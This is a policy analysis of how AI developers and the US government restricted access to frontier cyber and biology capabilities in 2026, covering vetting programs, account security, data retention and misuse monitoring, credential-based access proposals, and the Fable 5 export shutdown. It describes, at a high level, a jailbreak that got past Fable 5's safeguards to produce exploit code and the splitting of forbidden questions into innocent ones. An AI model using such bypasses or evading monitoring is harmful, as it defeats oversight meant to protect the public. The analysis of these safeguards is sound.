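None of these documents proves good intentions. A hacking certificate shows skill, which attackers also have, though a certified tester with a verified name has a career to lose. The documents also can't show who owns the system a team is about to attack, so Anthropic relies on the red team's word that each test is authorized. Vetting lets Anthropic judge the team instead of guessing about each request, but a dishonest member of a reputable team could still misuse the access.

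An organization with good paperwork may still be refused. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed other reasons for refusal, including the risk that a government could compel the organization to share access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns about where a capability might end up are reasonable, but an applicant can do little to disprove them.

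OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, trustworthiness, risk, intended use and ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is a judgment about usefulness, which fits poorly with OpenAI's promise in April to grant access by clear, objective criteria. A famous security company could easily meet this criterion, while an unknown but competent tester might not.

OpenAI also uses legal attestations, which are formal statements that applicants can be held to. Its August announcement doesn't give their wording. An attestation makes it harder for a member to claim ignorance of the rules and gives OpenAI a clear reason to end access, but it won't stop someone who is willing to lie.

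### Keeping intruders out of approved accounts

Vetting a team achieves little if someone else can use its account. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment in April never had to pass Anthropic's vetting. Both companies therefore set conditions for how members protect their access.

Defense Access organizations must currently use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret code that a program uses to reach the model, so a thief who copies one can use it until the owner replaces it.

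Anthropic will tighten both rules on 15 December. Defense Access will require phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key that won't work on a fake login page, and will no longer allow static or long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a system the organization already runs and receives a temporary credential.

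Red Team organizations must use phishing-resistant authentication and company accounts and devices, control outgoing network connections, and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic gives inconsistent instructions on API keys for these two tiers. In the list of controls it asks organizations to replace keys weekly, but in the setup steps it asks them not to use keys at all.

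Anthropic can enforce some of these conditions itself. For example, a Console workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. For other conditions, such as background checks, the organization only has to attest that it complies.

OpenAI is strictest with individuals. In August it announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware security keys from 1 September, but it later gave existing users until 1 October. An applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register two secure sign-in methods, including a physical key. A passkey stored in software doesn't count as the physical key. OpenAI then turns off password logins, codes sent by text or email, and ordinary email recovery, before checking the person's ID. These rules block the easiest ways to steal an account, but they are hard on hobbyists, because someone who loses every key and recovery code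 may lose the account for good.

OpenAI's own verification failed at least once. In August, OpenAI fixed a technical fault and removed access from the individual Blue accounts it affected. Some of their owners had to apply again. This suggests that OpenAI had admitted people without a valid check, but the company didn't say how many or report any misuse.

### A two-person firm applies

A hypothetical firm has two penetration testers. They registered the business 18 months ago, have a website and a few clients, and use Claude on a Team plan. Both have passed the OSCP, a practical hacking exam. The firm has no accreditation and no CVE credit.

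| What the firm needs | Anthropic, Red Team Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | Claude Console or Enterprise | An approved business organization or workspace |
| Identity | Business details, plus the applicant's ID and perhaps a selfie | Verification information that OpenAI requests |
| Evidence of its work | Registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference | Information about its capabilities and planned work |
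| Permission to test clients' systems | Separate approval from Anthropic | Explicit authorization to test each system |

The firm would first have to open a Console account with Anthropic, because Team plans qualify only for Defense Access. From that account, it could apply through Anthropic's route for smaller firms, which requires all four kinds of evidence in the table. The firm barely meets these requirements. If one partner had no certificate, or the firm were eight months old, it would qualify only for Defense Access unless it had at least one recent CVE credit in its name.

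The two partners would also have to attest to the security controls, including background checks. Each would be vouching for the other unless they paid an outside company to do the checks.

Approval would still not let the firm work for clients, because every CVP tier initially covers only an organization's own systems. The firm would need to apply again to offer a "managed service", explaining how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. Its staff would have to review everything before delivery, and clients could never prompt Claude or see its raw answers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that such limits exist because a person who receives only a patch or an alert can't try to steer a model toward harm, as someone with direct access could.

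Anthropic aims to decide on managed services in about a week. If Anthropic meets its targets, the firm would wait about three weeks in total, or longer while the Red Team queue lasts. Serving clients before approval would break the program's terms and could get the firm removed.

At OpenAI, the partners could each apply for Blue as individuals, but Blue isn't meant for penetration testing, and they would face the same restrictions as anyone else on the newest models. For Red, they would have to apply as a business. OpenAI doesn't publish a minimum age or size for businesses, so the partners couldn't tell in advance whether they would qualify. Their application would most likely stop here, and they might not learn why.

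If OpenAI accepted the partners, their client work would be simpler than under Anthropic's rules. OpenAI lets members test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, so a signed agreement with the client should cover the firm's own testing. The partners couldn't give the client access to the model or build it into a product. OpenAI also bans "customer-facing workflows", so a careful firm would ask whether that includes its reports to clients.

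Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification, and its support staff couldn't override the result.

### Why Anthropic wants to keep the data

Anthropic requires CVP members to accept data retention unless they have an exemption. An ID check happens once, but a member can start misusing the model months later, or a thief can take over the account. Keeping prompts and answers for a while lets Anthropic look for behavior that doesn't fit the customer, much as a bank monitors transactions after opening an account.

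It could also check each request on arrival and then delete it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this isn't enough, because the most sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report. An operation against roughly 50 organizations used an AI agent that handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request in such an operation might look harmless on its own.

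This is a good argument for keeping data for some period, but it doesn't establish how long. Anthropic chose 30 days for Mythos-class models. If an attacker spread the work over three months, the records would contain only part of it at any one time.

The requirement conflicts with zero data retention, under which an AI company keeps none of a customer's prompts or answers. In July, Anthropic told API customers with zero data retention that they could join the CVP by opening a separate workspace with retention turned on. A separate workspace may suit a team that tests demonstration software, but it doesn't help one whose prompts contain the confidential records it is protecting.

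The conflict grew when Anthropic applied the 30-day rule to all use of Mythos-class models, including through other companies' clouds. According to *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the change affected only organizations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept other customers' data. But those organizations included important customers. Banks and health companies, for example, may have rules about who can see legal advice or drug-safety reports. They may also have to change contracts and notify their own customers when another company starts storing their data.

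Anthropic announced an alternative on 1 September, after customer pushback reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems, or in some cases the cloud provider's, scan a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse. They send warnings to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee reads the conversations.

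*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where a company stores data, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. EFS changes where the data is stored and limits who can read it, but the data still exists. "Zero retention" here means only that Anthropic keeps nothing, so EFS can't satisfy a customer whose rules forbid any copy.

EFS is also better suited to some threats than others. If a thief steals an employee's login, or an AI agent starts doing things nobody asked for, the customer wants to know and has good reason to act. If the customer's own security team is misusing the model, the warning may go to those same people. Checks on individual requests would still apply, but Anthropic would lose the human review it normally requires in the CVP.

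EFS entered public beta in late November, but in early December it was not yet a general route into the CVP. Organizations that already had a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos could use the CVP for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, didn't support human review of automated warnings, so only exempt organizations could use the CVP there. A small firm without an exemption would have to let Anthropic keep its data, and might first need its clients' consent to share details of their systems.

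Admission to Daybreak doesn't give a customer zero data retention, and customers who need it must arrange it separately with OpenAI. For GPT-6 Cyber, a project with zero retention must also have OpenAI's Private Safety Processing set up. The Stack described the policy OpenAI introduced in August as similar to EFS.

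## How is access to biological capabilities restricted?

A security team can name the computers it has permission to attack, but a biologist often has no comparable way to show that a question is harmless. A question about how the immune system recognizes a virus could come from a vaccine developer or from someone planning an attack, and a filter that sees only the text must treat both alike. Asking users to explain their purpose doesn't solve this, because an attacker can invent an explanation. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that work on preventing jailbreaks can't solve it either, because the missing information is about the user.

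Some legitimate research also looks dangerous because part of it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

### Stricter safeguards for everyone

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its safety policy. According to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, though it had not established that it could. That September, Anthropic (2025) explained that the new safeguards focused narrowly on certain weapons-related tasks.

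OpenAI was preparing similar protections. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company wrote that these were hard to test because most people who are good at breaking AI models can't judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and most biologists have no experience breaking them. OpenAI paired the two groups for its most sophisticated tests. Both companies made exceptions for some vetted scientists, but the programs described below date from 2026.

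Anthropic blocked much more when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its tests indicated that the model could significantly help a malicious user, so it blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model instead. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

On 7 August Anthropic introduced that filter, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an explainer from a life-sciences consultancy, reports that blocks of all kinds fell by 67% on the Claude website but by only 7% for API customers. Presumably few of the blocked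 API requests had been everyday health questions.

The 85% figure shows that the filter became less annoying, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the filter missed. BioTIER, the refusal test mentioned earlier, is a better measure of that. Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of its hazardous prompts, according to IntuitionLabs, so roughly one in 17 got through.

### Anthropic's program for life scientists

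Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August. Members use a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research and development. The model keeps its other safeguards, including those against hacking, and still has biology filters. IntuitionLabs found that Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers for the same categories as Fable 5, but with a different threshold.

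When Mythos 5.1 was released in September, only a set of US organizations had access, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. IntuitionLabs described the LSVP as an invite-only beta at the time and noted that Anthropic had explained the vetting only at a high level. Scientists could therefore find out what the program offered but not its requirements for admission, whereas security teams had a fairly exact list of documents to collect.

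Verified scientists can still face restrictions. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to laboratories whose leaders could show that they worked at an academic or nonprofit institution. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* warned that biologists and chemists among the recipients would still be limited to the weaker Opus models. Anthropic's AI for Science program also requires a biosecurity assessment of researchers' projects when they apply for free credits.

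### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI has one program for its ordinary models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models it built for life-science research.

| Route | Who may apply | What approved users get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | OpenAI's ordinary models, for approved work such as vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organizations with a business agreement | Rosalind 5.5 for everyday work such as literature reviews, data analysis and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring |
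| Rosalind Research | The same organizations, after further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research for advanced biology; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind without API access |

GPT-Rosalind launched in April for large US customers and became available worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in a test of practical research skills. A laboratory without access therefore had a less capable model for some tasks, as well as fewer permissions, but it lost nothing on the other five tasks by using GPT-5.4.

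To qualify for the first version, an organization had to be doing legitimate research with "clear public benefit", have someone accountable for safety, and limit access to people with an approved need. OpenAI's *Request access* also required the applicant's government ID and basic information about the business. The current process has more steps. A verified member of the organization applies and describes the planned research, OpenAI reviews the application, and a verified owner or administrator then accepts the terms. Administrators then have to give each scientist access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Approval covers internal work only, so a company can't build GPT-Rosalind into a product for its customers.

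OpenAI's approach to insiders is clearest in its terms for ordinary models. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the attestations cover channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and must cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over use that broke the terms.

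OpenAI can ask for further documents, but it mostly relies on what the organization says about itself. A front company set up for an attack has no reputation or budget to lose by lying, as a university does, and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter the people behind it. OpenAI's biology programs also have no route for a scientist who works alone, though its lower cybersecurity tier does.

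### Can an institution vouch for its scientists?

Before these programs began, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggested that AI developers report how they collect bank-style know-your-customer information from people who want access to certain dangerous biological capabilities, and how they limit each user to what the work requires.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman et al., 2026) develops the idea further and proposes three tiers of protection. Research institutions vouch for their own scientists, software screens the AI tool's output, and the provider monitors each scientist's use of the tool for behavior that doesn't fit the stated research.

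The system relies mostly on the first tier, which assumes that an institution knows its scientists well enough to vouch for them. The institution usually knows more about them than an AI company could learn from a passport. It can confirm that a person works there and has a reason to study viruses, which would stop a stranger with a convincing story.

It would do much less to stop an insider. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had died before prosecutors could file charges, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the attacker's employer could readily have vouched for him.

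The other two tiers are supposed to catch such a person. Monitoring might flag a plant scientist who suddenly starts asking about human viruses. It is much less likely to flag a virologist whose approved project already involves the virus in question, and that is the insider with the most useful skills. Screening the output is not a sure backup. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues that current filters can't reliably catch dangerous synthetic proteins.

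An institution also has a reason not to report misuse by its own people. Hiding misuse breaches OpenAI's terms, but reporting it could lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organization's access without a refund. A large university can at least assign someone outside the laboratory to watch for misuse, which a tiny start-up can't do. An institution's vouching would be more reliable if an outside body audited it and if prompt reporting protected the institution's access.

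### Matching credentials to answers

Wybitul's framework bases access on the content of the model's answer rather than on the user's employer. Experts sort the knowledge in a field into categories by risk, and the AI company decides what proof a user needs for each category. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, some laboratory protocols require an ID check, and certain details about viruses require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, the system classifies it and checks whether the user has the right credential. If the category is unclear, the system can log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it.

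Users can get around ordinary safeguards by breaking a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones, which the model will answer. Wybitul would have the model refuse these too unless the user has been verified, so an attacker would need real credentials.

The framework assumes that experts can separate knowledge used mostly for harm from knowledge that ordinary research needs. Wybitul notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists both weapons and their ingredients, but concedes that some knowledge may be essential to both harm and ordinary research. The vaccine example suggests that this overlap is common in biology. Where the knowledge can't be separated, restricting access depends entirely on the credential, and a biosafety certificate is no better evidence of good intentions than a hacking certificate.

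A certificate would still keep out amateurs, but a certified attacker could gain a lot from a highly capable model. Wybitul cites a study in which AI models had more practical knowledge than 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic now says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. This weakens the argument that models help amateurs most because experts already know the material.

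Wybitul also argues that the framework can help legitimate users without reducing safety. If the company requests verification only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users gain an option and lose nothing. But verification creates accounts that unlock dangerous answers, which gives attackers a reason to steal them. The effect on safety therefore depends on how well users protect their accounts.

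The burden on users may be larger than it looks. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, which AI companies would probably accept. But a low average hides the effect on a doctor or biology student who is blocked every day, as it did with Fable 5.

Wybitul suggests the most ambitious version, which would put sensitive knowledge in separate parts of the model that switch on only when needed. An attacker who evaded detection would then also lose access to that knowledge. The proposal is still entirely theoretical. Filters that check a model's answers already exist, but they are often less capable than the model and can miss content that the model can interpret. In practice, OpenAI's division between Discovery and Research is a much coarser form of the same idea, with two levels of access for whole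 organizations.

### Design tools that anyone can download

Both proposals need a provider that can refuse a request, and many specialized biological AI tools have no such provider. Scientists use these tools to predict how proteins behave or to design new proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

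Researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), apparently describing the same study, adds that 23% of the best tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. These percentages correspond to 13 high-risk tools, 8 of them fully open source. Thirteen tools are too few to support a precise percentage, though an attacker may need only one tool. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

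Some developers restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its protein-design system. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, discusses a broader approach in which governments would identify the riskiest tools and limit them to researchers with relevant expertise. It also describes starting with less restrictive measures, such as voluntary guidelines for developers and risk assessments based on published research.

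Managed access makes the most sense for a new tool that is both riskier and clearly better than what people can already download. It can do little about the 8 open tools because, as with Meta's LLaMA, downloaded copies cannot be recalled. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* concludes that governments should put more effort into making vaccines and treatments quickly, which would help whichever tool an attacker used.

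Restricting general models may still limit what people can do with open tools. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source tools and had it design proteins that attach to chosen targets. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. This wasn't a controlled comparison with human experts using the same tools, but it suggests that a strong model gets more out of these tools than most people do. Anthropic can decide who uses the model, even though anyone can use the tools.

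### How DNA companies check their customers

Someone who designs a dangerous organism on a computer still has to make it, and may need to order DNA from a company. Many DNA suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a legitimate laboratory, as they did long before AI companies began vetting biologists.

The checks have an uneven record. In a test made public in 2024, MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, sent 38 companies disguised orders for fragments of a historical pandemic virus, and 36 shipped the DNA. AI could make the sequence check even less reliable. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that newly designed threats would not match anything on the list. Checks on the customer would then become more important, because they don't depend on recognizing the sequence. Tests like MIT's don't measure how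 many people never placed a suspicious order because they expected questions.

A DNA company has more time to check a customer than an AI company does. It ships a physical product to an address and can hold the package until the customer explains the order, while a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds. However, the AI company may see more of the project, because its records can include months of questions from the same account. Buyers can split an order among several DNA companies, much as an attacker can divide a project among several chatbots.

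## How did the US government come to influence who gets new models?

Until June 2026, AI companies decided for themselves which customers got their strongest models first. The US government had instead spent years working on identity checks for people who rent computing power, but had not finished them. Then, in less than four weeks, President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI limited a launch to about 20 customers at the administration's request. By autumn, officials had a say in who counted as a "trusted partner", but they had not published the rules for becoming one.

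### Identity checks for renting computers

In January 2021, at the end of his first term, Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Joe Biden extended the plan to AI in an executive order of 30 October 2023. Commerce published a proposal covering both orders in January 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, set out the reasoning in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data, spy and attack critical infrastructure, then quickly moving to other servers. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were, so investigators had no one who could identify the hackers. BIS also worried that hackers could rent enough computing power to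 train an AI model to help them.

Under the proposal, cloud companies would check the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with hacking. If Commerce linked a country or person to a pattern of attacks, it could restrict or ban accounts from that country or belonging to that person. A cloud company with a good program for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

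At the time, cloud companies normally asked new customers for little more than an email address and a payment method. When the Commerce Department consulted the public in 2021, some respondents predicted that skilled hackers would get around any identity check, and most expected substantial costs. Others warned that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to cloud companies outside the United States. The best hackers probably would get around a check, but it could still help investigators if it made switching servers slower.

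Commerce's comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct. The identity checks also rested on Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could presumably have finished that part.

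It had not done so when VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* appeared in 2026. VOVE ID sells identity checks and was telling readers that such rules were coming, so it had no reason to understate their progress. The company also noted that Commerce had already made KYC a condition of export licenses for advanced AI chips.

Even if the rule had been finished, it would mostly have identified people who rent computers, such as those training their own models. By 2026 officials were more worried about people using models that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained.

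### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's administration had generally left AI developers alone, but Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview in April made that approach harder to maintain. In late May, the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on advanced models, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

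The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would work together to choose those partners.

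Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, concluded that developers still decided when to release a model and that the government had no veto. That reading of the order was accurate, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law.

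### The ban on foreign nationals

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to some partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defenders. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the company to get an export license before letting any foreign national use either model. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

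Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic asked only some Claude users for ID, and its existing bans depended on where customers were or who owned their company.

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each request, including people who worked for its customers. None of the identity checks that AI companies had introduced since 2025 was nearly that extensive. Collecting passports from Claude users would not have been enough, because many businesses build Claude into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that an internal tool might automatically send a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

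### Was there a good security reason?

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which is based on a copy of his letter. He acted after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and, for one of them, written code showing how to exploit it.

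Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The administration also said that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on a report like this. If Anthropic cuts off a spy agency's account, the agency still knows about the flaws it has already found. And one demonstration doesn't establish how much a skilled agency could do with the same method.

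Anthropic answered that the method didn't expose anything dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known, and did not mention the exploit code. The company disclosed the code on 30 June, together with its own tests. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

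Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that wasn't also present in publicly available models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis, and that if the United States wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

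Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the directive at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He referred questions about that analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the company improved them. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

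On the public evidence, the critics have the better argument about Amazon's demonstration. The wider fear that China or Russia would want to use a Mythos-class model is quite plausible, but it was just as plausible on 9 June, when Anthropic released the two models. Officials may have had classified information that would change this assessment.

### The legal theory

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Commerce seeks sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments on license applications, but it can send an is-informed letter without it. Kessler confirmed that this letter had no interagency review.

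Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the letter surprised export lawyers. People use Fable 5 remotely and don't receive a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access, so its sponsors evidently thought BIS needed a new law to do that.

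A year before the directive, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* had concluded that no US export control would restrict renting cloud computing once Commerce repealed a Biden-era rule on AI exports. If Lutnick's theory is correct, Commerce can stop any American company from serving foreigners through an API. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, which left the courts little time to decide whether he had.

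### What the shutdown cost defenders

In a letter on 14 June, cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, writing that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Reuters counted more than 80 signatures on 15 June, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) counted more than 100 on 16 June. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defenses before attackers had similar tools. She also pointed out that many people on security teams aren't US citizens, so even a ban that spared Americans would have split those teams.

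The signatories worked for companies that wanted the models back, and nobody measured how many flaws went unrepaired because of the shutdown. The shutdown lasted two weeks for the first Mythos 5 users. A shortage of people to write patches was already delaying repairs, so it may have done less harm than the letter suggests.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, worried more about the precedent. He expected companies to spend their time "competing for political favors" instead of pleasing customers. Anthropic had reason to fear that kind of competition. It had already refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This history is a reason to suspect retaliation, though the administration also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which suggests it was not only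 punishing Anthropic.

### Two lists on 26 June

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex to a second letter, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked diligently for two weeks to protect both security and American leadership in AI.

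Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it was the version with strong safeguards. Officials could read a list of the organizations that would use Mythos 5, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Officials seem to have trusted vetted users more than safeguards, which is also the idea behind the companies' own programs for defenders.

The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. O'Brien reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers, none of them publicly named. Officials approved the customers one by one, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's wording could also mean that officials only received a list of partners, but according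 to the news reports, they could remove names from it.

OpenAI objected to the arrangement but accepted the limits as the quickest way to a wider release. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. The objection was partly self-interested, since OpenAI loses sales when it can't sell a model. OpenAI also runs private previews of its own, but those mostly cover versions of its models with fewer restrictions, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was the version it planned to sell to everyone.

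Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. Trahan favored regulating AI and had co-written a bipartisan bill to do so. Anthropic similarly supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

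OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI had evaluated the model and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). In his letter to Anthropic, he tied the decision to the company's commitments, including one to proactively detect and address security problems, DW reported.

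| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Public | Some Glasswing partners | Not released |
| 12 June | No one | No one | Not released |
| 26 June | No one | Approved US organizations | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | Public | Approved US organizations, with more partners to follow | About 20 approved customers |

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the method had allowed only routine defensive work, so users got more false alarms for very little extra security.

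Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Some of this expanded existing work, since the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's method would have scored very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might therefore have prevented the shutdown, or at least given both sides specific criteria to discuss.

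### Gold Eagle and the meaning of "voluntary"

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in June. Its assigned job was to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they were real and help distribute patches. The order gave it no role in choosing who could use a model.

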